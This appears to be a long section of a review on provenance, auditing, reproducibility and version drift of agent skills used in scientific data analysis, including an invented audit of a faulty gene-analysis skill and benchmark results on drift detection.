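An auditor needs both source provenance and run provenance. Without run provenance, an auditor who finds a fault in a skill can't tell which results it affected. Run provenance identifies the results that used the skill, but not where the fault came from. If it came from the original source, other skills extracted from that source may share it.

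### An audit of a suspect number

In a hypothetical case, a paper reports that a drug changed the activity of 1,130 of the 15,000 genes tested. A reader who knows similar experiments expected about 400 and asks for an audit.

1. The auditor starts with the laboratory's run record. The agent opened version 1.3 of a skill for comparing gene activity and ran its script. The record includes a hash of the skill's files, which is a short string calculated from their contents that changes if the contents do. The auditor downloads version 1.3 and gets the same hash, so this is the right copy.
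2. The script in version 1.3 keeps every gene with an uncorrected p-value below 0.05, whereas version 1.2 corrected for the number of genes. If 400 genes really changed and the script found them all, it would also report about 5% of the other 14,600. That is 730 false positives, for a total of 1,130.
3. The skill's test checked only for the genes known to differ in its artificial data and ignored false positives, so version 1.3 passed.
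4. The skill's source record points to a tutorial. Its author selects genes with p-values below 0.05 for a first plot and applies the correction two sections later. The extraction pipeline used the first passage and missed the second, so the auditor also checks the other skills that came from this tutorial.
5. A search of the run records finds 12 more analyses in which the agent opened version 1.3. In four of them, the agent wrote its own code and included the correction. The laboratory has to rerun the other eight.

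The arithmetic in step 2 is a strong hint, but the auditor should still rerun the original analysis with the correction and check whether the number falls to about 400. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a record linking a skill to a run establishes an association but doesn't show that the skill caused the outcome.

Step 5 can also miss copies of the faulty skill. In SkillCenter's collection of public skills, Sha and colleagues found 41 copies of one skill for editing presentations, spread over 35 repositories. The instructions were identical, but the headers differed, so every file had a different hash and a search for one hash would have found only one copy. They found the rest by comparing overlapping sequences of words, although this method missed a reworded copy of another skill.

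*The Decomposition Is the Fingerprint* (2026) proposes a separate fingerprint for each component of a skill, which should let an auditor recognise the same code when it appears with new instructions. The paper's method for calibrating similarity scores still needs validation on new skills. For now, an auditor can use a hash to identify the exact version of a skill and a text comparison to look for related skills.

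### What SkillFoundry's dashboard shows

An auditor can use SkillFoundry's web dashboard to trace a skill to its sources. According to Shen and colleagues, users can open the resources a skill came from on its page, along with its specification, metadata, reference documents and tests. The dashboard also shows each skill's verification status, domain and computing profile, and users can search and filter the library by such details. A separate view places the skill in the domain tree and summarises how well the library covers each branch.

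Access to the tests is especially useful because the "verified" label doesn't show how demanding they were. In the invented audit, an auditor who read the test would see that it ignored false positives.

The dashboard would help less with finding the tutorial passage, because Shen and colleagues describe links to sources but not to particular passages. An auditor might have to search a long manual for the sentence behind an instruction. They also don't describe a record of which analyses used each skill, so an auditor would have to get that from the laboratories that ran the analyses.

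### SkillCenter's quotation rule

SkillCenter's sourcing is more precise. Sha and colleagues say it guarantees that each claim kept in a pipeline-made skill maps to an exact quotation from the source. The check happens while a model revises the skill.

Before each revision, the pipeline counts the draft's structural faults, such as missing sections, and the suggestions from an earlier review that the model has not yet addressed. It then calculates

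score = 100 × structural faults + unaddressed suggestions.

A draft with three faults and five open suggestions scores 305, and the goal is 0. The model rewrites the draft and must give a short quotation for each improvement it claims, which a program then checks. The pipeline keeps the better-scoring version and repeats this until the score reaches 0 or the model has made three passes. Sha and colleagues report that most skills reach 0 within two passes, but they haven't yet counted passes across the library.

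This procedure is narrower than the guarantee. It checks the improvements that the model claims during revision, but the paper doesn't describe a similar check of every statement in the first draft. A statement from that draft may have no quotation if the reviewing model had no suggestions about it.

Sha and colleagues also don't report how often claims lack support across the library. The closest figure comes from one example, a skill for automated security reviews of code. The program found quotations for seven of eight claimed improvements, and a second pass resolved the eighth, though the paper doesn't explain how. Even if those eight were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the first-pass failure rate would run from less than 1% to 53%. An auditor would also want to know what share of claims in the published skills are unsupported. People could estimate this to within about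 five percentage points by checking 400 randomly chosen claims against their sources.

### How an exact quotation can mislead

Sha and colleagues describe the rule as "traceability, not verification" because a quotation can match its source even when the source is wrong or outdated. For example, if a paper's methods section gives the wrong dose for a reagent, a skill can quote that wrong dose word for word.

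An exact quotation can also mislead when it is taken out of context. In the invented audit, the tutorial did select genes with p-values below 0.05, but only for a first plot. If a manual warns "do not normalise the counts before this step", the words "normalise the counts before this step" match the manual exactly but reverse its meaning.

SkillCenter's fruit-fly skill, described earlier, has a milder version of this problem. Its evidence section quotes a finding that one genetic variant is sufficient "(in that subset)" to produce an interaction between diet and genes. The quotation includes the qualifier but doesn't identify the subset, so a reader has to open the paper to find out which one it is.

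The rule still helps an auditor because it leads directly to a passage, and reading the surrounding paragraphs takes much less time than searching a whole source. SkillCenter's release also includes the text the pipeline extracted from each source, along with a hash, so the auditor can see the text the model was given even if a web page has since changed. The library records the source of every skill, so someone who learns that a paper has a serious error can find all the skills based on it.

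The licence records are less complete. Of the skills from SkillCenter's pipeline, 32,655 (more than a quarter) have no standard licence identifier, which matters to anyone who wants to redistribute them. At least 90% of these skills must have come from sources other than web pages, because the pipeline made only 3,130 skills from web pages. This contradicts Sha and colleagues, who attribute most of the gaps to web pages.

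### Authors, versions and citations

Four of the 163 skills in K-Dense's library name no author. Kassis and colleagues caution that these skills didn't necessarily come from outside the company, but readers lack the information to judge their origin. An author's name gives an auditor someone to ask, but it doesn't show that the author is a specialist or that anyone else reviewed the skill.

Every skill in the library has its own version number, separate from the library's release number. K-Dense's latest 100 releases averaged about 9.7 a month, so a citation of the library alone could refer to any of dozens of different collections. Kassis and colleagues ask researchers to cite their paper together with the release tag and, if a result depended on a particular skill, to give that skill's name and version. A methods section might therefore include "Scientific Agent Skills v2.65.0, analytical-method-validation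 1.0". For clinical, regulatory and imaging skills, they also ask researchers to state the limits on use given in the skill itself.

Researchers can install a fixed release with an option that records the tag:

`gh skill install K-Dense-AI/scientific-agent-skills --pin v2.65.0`

Kassis and colleagues note that this records which instructions were available, not whether they were correct or up to date. Version numbers also distinguish copies of a skill only if maintainers change them when they edit it. ClawBio's repaired drug-response skill had the same version number as a copy listed months earlier, so a run record should also include a hash of the skill.

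A skill can also help create run provenance. K-Dense's database-lookup skill, which covers 78 public databases, includes an instruction to record the address queried and the access date with each result. If a database later corrects an entry, an auditor can tell whether the agent retrieved the data before or after the correction.

### A list of skills for each run

A citation covers only the skills that the researchers thought were important. Xia and colleagues propose a fuller record for each run, which they call a runtime skill bill of materials, or Skill-BOM. The name comes from software bills of materials, which list the components in a piece of software. A Skill-BOM would distinguish skills by what happened to them during the run:

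| Status | Meaning | Use in an audit |
|---|---|---|
| Installed | The host had access to the skill | Shows what the agent could have used |
| Exposed | The model saw the skill's name and description | Reveals possible influence from skills the agent never opened |
| Activated | The host loaded the skill's instructions or applied its code | Narrows the search for a faulty procedure |
| Excluded | The host kept the skill out of the run | May explain why the agent improvised or used another skill |

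Each entry would also include the skill's source and version and any relevant decisions about the agent's permissions. If one skill caused another to load, the record would link them.

The list should include exposed skills because Tank and Nama attributed regressions to the descriptions of skills that were never opened. A list of only activated skills would have omitted the skills behind all of those regressions.

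Evidence that an agent activated a skill doesn't show that it followed the skill. In an example from Xia and colleagues, Claude reads the instruction files of Anthropic's PDF skill. The log shows that Claude loaded the files, but not whether it carried out the instructions. An auditor therefore also needs the commands the agent ran and the files it produced.

A host could write the list during the run, or someone could reconstruct it later from separate logs. Reconstruction avoids storing another record, but it works only if the logs still exist and use the same identifiers for runs and skills.

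A list of all 163 K-Dense skills should take only about 25 kilobytes of storage per run, at roughly 150 bytes for each skill's name, version, status and hash. The greater burden is probably the engineering work needed to connect the records of loading, permissions and actions, and to keep them for as long as someone might question the result. Xia and colleagues don't measure the storage or engineering work required, but they warn that incomplete records can create "false assurance". In the invented audit, a list that left out the gene-activity skill could lead someone to clear a faulty result.

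Current systems provide only part of this record. In October 2026, Xia and colleagues compared eight agent systems, mainly from their developers' documentation. Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot CLI could link the use of a skill to permission decisions and the results of actions, although Claude Code and Codex did so only if the user had set up the necessary logging. The documentation for the other five showed only some of these links.

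The documented event logs of Claude Code and Codex are among the better records, but they identify a skill without its revision. Copilot CLI keeps the skill text it loaded. The auditor in the example might not be able to tell from Claude Code's logs alone whether the agent had used version 1.2 or 1.3. A laboratory can avoid this problem by saving a copy of its skills directory with each analysis.

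Records of how a skill changed can have gaps too. Xia and colleagues tested Hermes Agent, an open-source system in which agents can propose changes to skills. Its log recorded hashes of the skill before and after each change but didn't link them to the proposal or to the decision to approve it. From that log, an auditor could see that a faulty revision had entered the library but not how it got approved.

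*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) proposes a way to detect changes before they affect a result. A certificate contains the model version and a hash of the list of approved skills and their versions. At run time, the system recalculates the hash and blocks access if it doesn't match. But for closed-source tools, the hash covers only a public description, such as the name, version and interface, so it would stay the same if the operator changed the code but not the description.

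### What a signature proves

A hash can reveal that a file has changed, but someone who replaces the file can also replace a hash published beside it. A cryptographic signature prevents this because the publisher signs the skill's hash with a private key that only they should have. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the files haven't changed since the holder of the private key signed them.

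A signature identifies the publisher only if users can reliably tell whose key it is. It is also no evidence that the procedure is right. If the publisher had signed version 1.3 of the gene-activity skill, the signature would be valid and the skill would still report 730 false positives. The signature would help the auditor confirm that the fault was in the published version rather than added later.

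Jiang and colleagues describe how attackers have uploaded malicious skills to public marketplaces, which is one reason for the interest in signing. Yet *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) reports that in February 2026 OpenClaw, a large open-source agent framework, required neither review nor a signature for skills on its marketplace. Bhardwaj's security tool doesn't sign skills either, although its file format has space for signed statements.

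Someone can also sign a statement about a skill, for example that it passed certain tests. The value of that statement depends on who signed it and whether others can check the evidence. Metere proposes that each host keep a list of trusted signers and limit the verification level each may vouch for. A signer without authority for the "tested" level couldn't give a skill that label, even with a valid signature. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) adds evidence files that the host can recheck without trusting whoever produced them. But that evidence concerns which resources a skill can access, so it doesn't help an auditor judge whether a statistical method is suitable.

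*Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps* (2026) describes a signed credential closer to what a scientist would want. It identifies the skill by its hash, gives the versions of the model and its surrounding software, and links to transcripts of test runs for the skill and for a comparison condition. Anyone can recalculate the scores from the recorded final state of each run. The test tasks depend partly on a public random value that appears only after the skill has been registered and the test settings fixed, which makes it hard to choose favourable tasks. The credential is still only as informative as its scoring program. If that program ignored false positives, the gene-activity skill could earn a valid credential, and recalculating the scores would not reveal the problem.

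## Does using a skill make an analysis reproducible?

An analysis is reproducible if someone else can get the same results by running the same code on the same data. A skill can help by moving the work into code that researchers can save. If the skill only gives instructions, the agent may carry them out differently each time.

### Rerunning an analysis without a model

*Designing reproducible large-language-model-assisted scientific analyses* (Dunn, Schultz and Musser, 2026) proposes testing whether someone can rerun the published analysis, from the input data to the results, without calling a language model. If the analysis fails this test, a later researcher needs the model as well as the data, the code and ordinary software to reproduce it.

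Their example is two skills meant to keep only the sequences above a minimum length from a FASTA file, a common type of text file for DNA and protein sequences. With the first skill, the model reads the file and writes out the qualifying sequences itself. With the second, the model writes and runs a Python script without reading the file itself.

Suppose a laboratory uses these skills on 10,000 sequences. With the first skill, repeating the step means asking a model again, and the model may miscount a sequence near the threshold. With the second, the laboratory can publish a script that anyone with Python can run on the same file. The agent might write a different script next time, but that doesn't matter if the laboratory has kept the one that produced its results.

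A script can pass this test and still be wrong. FASTA files often split a sequence over several lines, so a script that measured only the first line of each sequence would discard long sequences on every run. But a reader could find this mistake in the script, whereas the first skill would leave no code to inspect.

Dunn and colleagues accept that a model may be worth using for tasks that are hard to script, such as classifying images or interpreting untidy notes. For cleaning data, they suggest having the model identify formatting problems and write the corrections as code that a person can inspect. If an agent chose the steps of an analysis as it went along, researchers can turn the recorded steps into a Nextflow pipeline before publication.

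### What a fixed skill version leaves open

Dunn and colleagues compare a skill to a program's source code, and the model and host to the software that runs it. Using the same version of the skill keeps the instructions the same, but the result can still change for other reasons.

One source of variation is sampling, the partly random choice of each word or piece of a word. Setting the temperature to zero removes most of the deliberate randomness, but small numerical differences remain, for example when the provider's hardware processes requests in different batches, and these can grow over a long analysis. In a long session, the host may also summarise or drop earlier text from the model's input, possibly including part of the skill, and an update can change its rules for doing so. Finally, the provider can alter or withdraw the model.

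When a model remains part of the analysis, Dunn and colleagues recommend keeping a minimum record of each call. The table combines their two slightly different lists of what to record.

| Record | Example of what it could explain |
|---|---|
| Model name and version | A different answer after a model update |
| Host and its version, if visible | A change in how the host shortens long sessions |
| Prompt or skill, with its version | A change in the instructions |
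| Sampling settings, including any random seed | More variation at a higher temperature |
| Other inputs that affect the model | A different file or earlier message |
| Time of the call | An unannounced change by the provider |

An auditor would want a list of the skills used in each run, and the model's settings can be added to that list. The settings can help explain a discrepancy, but they can't make a withdrawn model available again. A model with public weights is easier to preserve, although an exact rerun may still depend on the hardware and the software that runs the model.

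Dunn and colleagues also recommend measuring whether the same model gives the same output when researchers repeat a step, and whether different models agree. Agreement between models matters more if the original model may become unavailable. Neither measure has a universal pass mark, because some analyses tolerate more variation than others.

A few repeat runs are only weak evidence that a step is stable. If ten runs all give the same result, the true chance of a different result could still be as high as 26% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). Sixty runs with the same result would bring that limit below 5%.

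Better skills may narrow the gap in pass rates between models. *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks* (2026) reports results for three models on 49 tasks. The gap between the best and worst average pass rates was 19 percentage points without skills, 16 with the original skills, and 10 after the researchers corrected inconsistencies in the skills. However, models with similar pass rates may still give different answers or use different methods.

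### Does an agent follow the same procedure every time?

Corpas and colleagues write that when an agent executes a skill, "it follows the same procedure every time". They also rate the reproducibility of agent-run exome analysis as high because the skill's specification is fixed, though they say the comparison containing this rating has no measured values.

The claim is reasonable for a skill whose script performs the whole analysis, if the agent runs it with the same data, options and software. It doesn't hold for agents in general, as other parts of the same article suggest. Corpas and colleagues define agentic genomics as work in which the agent chooses tools and settings and responds to errors as it goes. They also cite a review that found inconsistent tool recommendations for identical questions.

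An agent first has to open the skill. Lee, Lulla and colleagues (2026) point out in *Skill Roulette* that if an agent needs four skills and has an independent 60% chance of opening each, it will open all four only 13% of the time. Even at 95% per skill, an agent that needs ten skills, as in the median K-Dense example, would open all ten in only 60% of runs. Lee and colleagues plan to measure the real rates in 20,400 trials on software tasks, using two models in four hosts. Even after opening a skill, agents in SKILL-USE often departed from its procedure.

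### Measured variation between runs

In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) measured the variation in data analyses done without skills. They gave six models the same records of government appointments in New Brunswick, Canada. Each model had to identify reappointments, calculate a yearly reappointment rate for each organisation, and test whether that rate was related to the total number of appointments. They ran each of 48 configurations ten times, for 480 attempts.

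The estimated relationship varied in size and direction, even between runs with identical settings and sometimes at temperature zero. Most runs found no statistically significant relationship, but a few would have led a researcher to report one. Much of the variation came from how the models prepared the data. For example, they ordered tied records differently, which affected which appointment counted as the first, and some dropped records with no organisation name while others kept them.

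A skill could specify these choices, so it might remove much of this variation. But Cui and Alexander didn't test any skills, and their models wrote code without seeing its errors or revising it. Current agents can see errors and revise their code, which may make them more or less consistent.

A more capable model doesn't necessarily vary less. In *Discovering Models for Experimental Quantum Systems with Agentic AI* (2026), a research agent planned the analysis of each of two experiments 30 times from the same description. The researchers compared the candidate physical models in each pair of plans using

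F1 = 2 × shared candidates / total candidates in the two plans.

Two plans with five candidates each would score 0.6 if they shared three. The average score with Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 0.64 for one experiment and 0.84 for the other. With the stronger Claude Fable 5, the averages were 0.61 and 0.86.

Results can also vary between runs when agents use skills. *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) tests agents that write their own skills. With skills from the paper's own system, scores changed across five runs on 13 of 47 tasks. With skills from the other agents, scores changed on more tasks, possibly because those skills left more choices open. But each agent's skills covered a different set of tasks, so the comparison isn't direct.

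In *Self-Evolving Skills via Surrogate-Guided Solve-and-Reproduce* (2026), scores on 20 of 85 tasks differed between repeated trials, though the system may not have produced a skill for all 20. One skill contained a program for controlling heating and cooling. The agent ran the same program in three trials, but random sensor noise led to settling times of 50.0 and 58.5, which passed, and 77.5, which failed. Fixing the random seed would make such a program repeatable, but researchers would still need to try several seeds to find out whether it works reliably.

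Average scores can hide this instability because gains on one task can offset losses on another. When *MMG2Skill* (2026) repeated tests with and without skills, the average scores changed by only about two percentage points, but a scientist usually cares about the result of one particular analysis.

The clearest comparison between free reasoning and fixed code comes from database queries rather than science. Weber and Taneja (2026), in *Making Agents More Consistent*, asked four models the same 42 questions three times each. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote identical queries all three times for 26 questions, and the other models did so for 11 to 13. They then tested a system that filled in fixed query templates. For each of 456 inputs, it chose the same template and values on all five attempts.

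Exact wording is too strict a measure of reproducibility, because two different queries can return the same data. Sonnet answered 36 of the 42 questions correctly all three times, so on at least ten questions the wording of its queries changed but its answer stayed right. The other models' queries also had many differences in wording that didn't affect whether their answers were correct.

Fixed templates can also repeat a mistake. One question was how many "product-category" support tickets someone had resolved. The system looked for a category called "product-category" instead of "product" and returned 0, when the correct answer was 19. Weber and Taneja acknowledge that such errors repeat exactly.

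There is very little direct evidence on whether scientific skills reduce variation. The scDRS trial had three runs with a skill and three without. With groups that small, and assuming normally distributed results, one group's standard deviation must be more than six times the other's for the difference to be statistically significant at the 5% level. With 20 runs per group, a ratio of about 1.6 would be enough. *Skill-File-Guided Virtual Screening* compared a search for potential drug molecules with and without a skill, but ran each version only once, so it could not measure variation.

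### Replay and reproducibility bundles

Corpas and colleagues want agents to have a deterministic replay mode as well as skills. This mode would use a log of the agent's decisions to repeat the same steps. If the agent originally chose a statistical package and a cutoff, the replay would use both without having the model choose again. They consider replay essential for regulatory audits and for comparing results between sites.

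*R-LAM* (2026) describes a system for scientific workflows in which the model proposes actions and separate software runs them in a fixed order, with controlled randomness and a recorded software environment. Failed actions stay in the log, so a reader can see what the agent tried before it succeeded. A researcher can also change one step and reuse the logged results from the earlier steps. The method assumes that outside tools give the same output for the same recorded input, which may not be true of a live database.

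A replay can reuse the model's stored outputs, so the model doesn't have to produce the same words again. But if a model classified an image in the original run, reusing its stored answer reproduces only the steps after the classification. To check the classification itself, a person would have to review the image or a model would have to classify it again.

For clinical use, Corpas and colleagues also ask for signed reproducibility bundles. ClawBio's bundles, which are for research rather than clinical use, give an idea of what one might contain:

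| File | Contents |
|---|---|
| `commands.sh` | The command that repeats the run |
| `environment.yml` | A suggested software environment |
| `checksums.sha256` | Hashes of selected output files |
| `runtime-lock.json` | Further details of the software, for some skills |

The project's descriptions of these bundles differ. According to ClawBio's architecture page, every analysis comes with commands for reproducing it without the agent and hashes of all its input files. According to the package page, many analyses have a bundle, the contents vary by skill, and some replays need the original inputs. That page also describes hashes of outputs rather than inputs. A good bundle should include both, because output hashes can reveal that a rerun gave a different result, and input hashes would help someone find out whether the data had changed.

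The package page also claims that skills "execute identically" whichever model calls them. This can be true of a script that works on local files, but a model may choose a different skill or options. Some ClawBio skills also query online databases or use a model themselves. In one, Claude reads a drug's name and dose from a photograph of its packaging, and a script then looks up the user's genetic results. A saved command containing the name and dose could repeat the lookup without a model, but it would not repeat Claude's reading of the photograph.

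Developers can test how much of a skill library runs without a model. *ClinAgent* describes nine skills for processing clinical trial data. Six ran on a public dataset using only fixed code and open-source software, and anyone can repeat these tests from a fresh copy of the repository. The other three need either study-specific prompts for a model or the commercial statistics program SAS.

Even when no model is involved, it may be unrealistic to expect a repeated analysis to produce identical files. The BASALT Guide's *Reproducibility and reporting*, written for users of software that recovers genomes from mixed microbial samples, warns that hardware, parallel processing and database releases can affect the output. It advises researchers to state what level of reproducibility they intend. For many analyses, agreement within a stated numerical tolerance would be a more useful goal than identical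 files.

### One software environment per skill

A saved command is useful only if the right software is available. This is difficult to ensure in K-Dense's library because the skills' requirements conflict. Kassis and colleagues report that ten skills need an older version of Python than the project uses. Some pairs of skills need incompatible versions of packages such as NumPy, which many scientific programs use for numerical work.

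If an agent installed the packages for two skills in the same environment, the second installation could replace a package version that the first skill needed. The first skill might then crash, or run with different default settings and return a different result.

K-Dense tests each skill in a temporary environment built from a saved list of requirements. This prevents one skill's packages from affecting another's, though the hosted test machines can't install 18 of the dependencies this way.

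The solution applies to K-Dense's tests, not to users' analyses. An agent that combines ten skills may need several environments, and researchers would have to save each one, along with the files passed between them. Kassis and colleagues note that reproducing a run also requires the data and, for online databases, the dates of access. They haven't tested whether a skill runs the same way on different hosts.

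Some skills can avoid package conflicts by using less software. The K-Dense skill for validating laboratory methods calculates its statistics using only Python's standard library, so it needs no scientific packages.

### A rerun that exposed a flaw

*Mechanical Engineering Skills* (Chandrasekhar, Barkley and colleagues, 2026) describes a library of 33 skills from Carnegie Mellon University, 19 of which are based on the laboratory's own research. The skills require the agent to get every important number from a program rather than do the arithmetic itself, so researchers can rerun the calculations without a model.

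The team reran five case studies by running the scripts directly from a fixed version of the library, and recorded the versions of Python and the main packages. All 68 checks that could run without optional software passed. The team describes the rerun as independent but doesn't name an outside group that carried it out. The rerun also didn't test whether an agent would choose the right skill or use it properly.

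One case study examined a skill that finds equations to fit experimental data. A model proposes the form of an equation, and a program fits the constants. In the example, an equation with eight constants predicts the stress in a material from its strain and temperature. At a temperature not used in the fitting, the equation's normalised error was 0.074, compared with 0.680 for a cubic polynomial.

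While redoing this fit, Chandrasekhar and colleagues found that the skill had been showing the model the score at the held-out temperature as it proposed equations. The model could therefore have favoured equations that did well on what was supposed to be the final test. If this happened in the search that produced the eight-constant equation, the error of 0.074 is probably too low. The corrected skill hides the score until the user has chosen an equation, and new tests check that it does.

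Checking only that the numbers matched would not have revealed the flaw, because refitting the same equation to the same data gives the same error no matter how the equation was found. The team reran only the fit, so the final calculation passes the test of rerunning without a model, but the model's original search has not been reproduced.

The same gap can hide selective reporting. Dunn and colleagues warn that a researcher could keep prompting an agent until it produced the result they wanted, then publish code that reruns perfectly. If an agent tried 12 independent versions of an analysis and there was no real effect, the chance that at least one would be significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95^12, or 46%. Versions that use the same data are usually related, which lowers the chance, but it would still normally be well above 5%.

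Skills could make selective reporting easier to detect. Corpas and colleagues suggest that researchers register a sequence of skills and settings before they collect their data. Anyone could then compare the plan with the log of what the agent ran. The log would have to include every run, because a bundle from only the chosen run would leave out the others.

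## How long does a skill's verification stay valid?

A test result applies to the versions of software, interfaces and data that the test used. If one of these changes later, a skill that nobody has edited can become wrong while still labeled "verified". Researchers call this drift.

*Repo2Skill-Evo* (Duan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill written for version 2.2.5 of Flask, a Python package for building websites. The skill still used the `FLASK_ENV` setting, which version 2.3.0 removed. A line that reads the related property `app.env` would now crash, but a line that sets `FLASK_ENV` would still run and Flask would ignore it. Similarly, if a statistics package changed its default filter, a skill that relied on the old default could finish normally and return a different list of genes.

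### Software decay before skills

Dunn and colleagues collect some of the evidence that scientific software was going out of date long before agents began using it. In 2019, Mangul and colleagues tried to install 98 published tools for analysing genes, proteins and other molecules, following each tool's instructions. They could not install 28%, and nearly half failed a stricter test of how easy they were to install. In 2020, Kern, Fehlmann and Keller found that about a quarter of nearly 2,500 bioinformatics web services were no longer available. In many such cases the source code still existed, but the software it needed had changed or disappeared.

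These figures don't give a failure rate for skills, because the tools differed in age and researchers now have better ways to preserve software. They also count failures that a user would notice. The host that runs a skill can change even faster. Dunn and colleagues note that Claude Code releases new versions almost daily.

### Turning a skill's assumptions into checks

Fan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation*, describe SkillGuard, a system that looks for drift before a skill fails. Its contracts are narrower than SkillFoundry's. Each one records a single assumption about the outside world as

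c = (t, r, v, e),

where t is the type of assumption, r is its role, v is the value to check and e is the passage it came from. The role is either operational, if the skill relies on the value, or incidental. A version number in an installation command is operational, but the same number in a comment is incidental.

To build these records, a program searches the skill for 15 kinds of pattern, such as web addresses, version numbers and import statements. A language model then adds assumptions that appear only in prose and assigns the roles. With Qwen3.6-Plus, the median skill yields 22 records. SkillGuard ignores incidental records. If it has a list of known changes, it raises an alert when an operational value matches the old value in a listed change of a compatible type. Without a list, it checks the values against live sources such as package registries and websites.

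Fan and colleagues tested SkillGuard on DriftBench, a benchmark they built from 49 software engineering skills in SWE-Skills-Bench. Qwen3.6-Plus proposed 422 changes that would make a skill out of date. After checks by a second model, by the researchers and against registry records, 174 skill-change pairs remained. The team added 107 real changes from package registries and changelogs.

The benchmark also includes 599 controls to measure false alarms. In 49 of these nothing changed, in 300 only the formatting changed, and in 250 a value changed that the skill didn't rely on. Human reviewers checked a random 20% of the benchmark and corrected details in 14 of 176 pairs, but they never had to change whether a pair counted as drift.

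The next table compares SkillGuard with other methods when the change was already known.

| Method | Drift detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the skill for the old text | 30% | 0% |
| Probing every address and version, whatever its role | 30% | 40% |
| Scanning declared dependencies for new versions | 11% | 10% |
| Extracting contracts in one pass with a language model | 45% | 0% |
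| SkillGuard with its best model | 76% | 0% |

SkillGuard raised no false alarms on the 599 controls, so its true false-alarm rate on cases like these is probably below 0.6%. Its detection rate is less certain, because it ranged from 24% to 76% across five models and the breakdown for the best model covers only 42 drifts. The counts below are calculated from the percentages in that breakdown, and the scientific examples are invented.

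| Type of drift | Example | Drifts | Detected | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web address change | A genome database moves its download page | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Version bump | A new release replaces the version a skill names | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| API migration | A package moves a function to another module | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Dependency update | A package starts to need a newer version of NumPy | 5 | 4 | 2 |
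| Configuration change | A filter's default setting changes | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| Deprecation | Developers withdraw a function | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Authentication change | A database starts to require a key | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Schema change | A results file has a new name for its p-value column | 5 | 3 | 2 |

SkillGuard did best on changes that amount to replacing one piece of text with another. None of the eight types covers a change in scientific standards, such as a revised dosing guideline.

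A live scan is a harder test because nobody tells the system what has changed. Before the scan, Fan and colleagues recorded that 22 of the 49 skills had drifted, although some of these may have been out of date when written. SkillGuard flagged 14 skills, including 12 of the 22, for a precision of 86% and a detection rate of 55%.

The team later decided that the two apparent false alarms were real drift. But one was a redirected documentation page, which the paper elsewhere gives as an example of a change that may be harmless, so the original 86% is the safer figure.

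### Repairing what has drifted

A model told only that a skill was stale repaired 2 of 20 skills. With a plain description of the change, it repaired 12 of 20, and with SkillGuard's failed contracts, 25 of 32 repairs succeeded. The difference between the last two results could be chance, but both show that a model needs information about what changed.

The 32 cases were the drifts that SkillGuard detected. It missed ten others, so it repaired 25 of 42 overall, or 60%. In a separate simulation of live monitoring, it detected 8 of 11 drifted skills and repaired three. A repair also counted as successful if the new value appeared in the skill's text and the old one was gone. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that meeting this criterion doesn't prove the repaired skill is correct.

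Repairs after a major software release can be much larger. Duan and colleagues studied 105 releases from 57 code repositories, mostly for AI software, and found a median of 92 outdated lines in each release's set of skills. They gave six agents the old skills and the exact code changes, then calculated

F1 = 2 × outdated lines changed / (all outdated lines + all old lines changed).

The best agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 69.7%. GPT-5.4 changed more of the outdated lines (74.6%), but about 44% of the lines it changed were not listed as outdated. MiniMax-M2.5 changed only 22.6% of the outdated lines. Newer models would probably do better. Duan and colleagues chose releases known to make skills outdated, so the results show how hard the repair is but not how often skills need it.

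Regularly rewriting skills is not a safe substitute for retesting them. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026), models rewrote skills for 30 rounds without any feedback on how well they worked. The pass rate on SkillsBench fell from 39.9% to 26.7% for GPT-5.6-Luna and from 52.9% to 40.2% for GPT-6.1-Sol. Most of the drop came from losing details that the models would not have supplied from their own knowledge, which are also the details that make it worthwhile to extract skills from specialist sources. Restoring those details recovered 10.4 points for GPT-5.6-Luna and 7.9 for GPT-6.1-Sol.

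### The upkeep of one scientific library

K-Dense publishes about 9.7 releases a month, so running its 85 non-automated test suites before every release would mean about 820 suite runs a month. The 20 automated suites run when someone proposes a relevant change to the repository, so a change in an outside package doesn't trigger them. *AEVAL* (2026), a testing system for skills, also starts its tests when someone changes a skill.

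K-Dense runs a security scan of the library every week, reusing earlier findings for unchanged skills, and repeats the full scan at least every 30 days. Manual review has lagged behind these scans. The latest manual review that Kassis and colleagues describe covered a scan from 27 July 2026. By 24 August, the library had nine more skills and the scan produced 171 more findings. The review concluded that none of the 33 critical findings in July was a real problem, but it did not cover the 34 critical findings in August.

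Even K-Dense's contributor guide has drifted. It understates the number of skills that include a file called `_common.py`.

### Copies that miss later corrections

In *From Registry to Repository*, Gao, Baltes and colleagues (2026) compared skills from the public registry skills.sh with skills in ordinary GitHub projects. They found 2,462 software engineering skills that developers had apparently copied from the registry, three-quarters of them almost word for word.

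Developers never changed 1,295 of these copies (53%) after adding them. Of those unchanged copies, 40.2% lacked at least one later update to the original. In another 689 cases, both the copy and the original had changed, and 429 of those copies did not incorporate the original's first update. By these figures, about 950 of the roughly 1,210 copies whose originals had changed, or 79%, missed an update.

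Some of those updates were probably unimportant, and the study's project histories end in May 2026, only seven months after Anthropic introduced the format. The researchers also didn't check whether any copy had stopped working. But if a library withdraws a skill's "verified" status, copies of the skill may keep the label, just as they may keep outdated instructions.

Gao and colleagues also examined how developers maintained 256 skills with no known original. Additions outnumbered removals by 6.1 to 1, and developers edited only 3.9% of the skills to keep up with new software releases. Old instructions can therefore remain beside new ones that contradict them.

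### Retesting, expiry, demotion and alerts

In February 2026, Jiang and colleagues wrote that current systems largely lack active drift detection. *Always-On Agents*, a survey published that June, found that most skill libraries don't retest a stored procedure before an agent uses it. The table compares four remedies.

| Remedy | What triggers it | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
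| Scheduled retesting | A date | Changes that the test doesn't exercise | Computing time and access to live services |
| Expiry | Age | Drift before the expiry date | Repeated review of skills that still work |
| Automatic demotion | Repeated failures | Wrong results that produce no error | Loss of useful skills after temporary faults |
| Dependency alerts | A change in software or data | Dependencies that nobody recorded | Time spent on false alarms |

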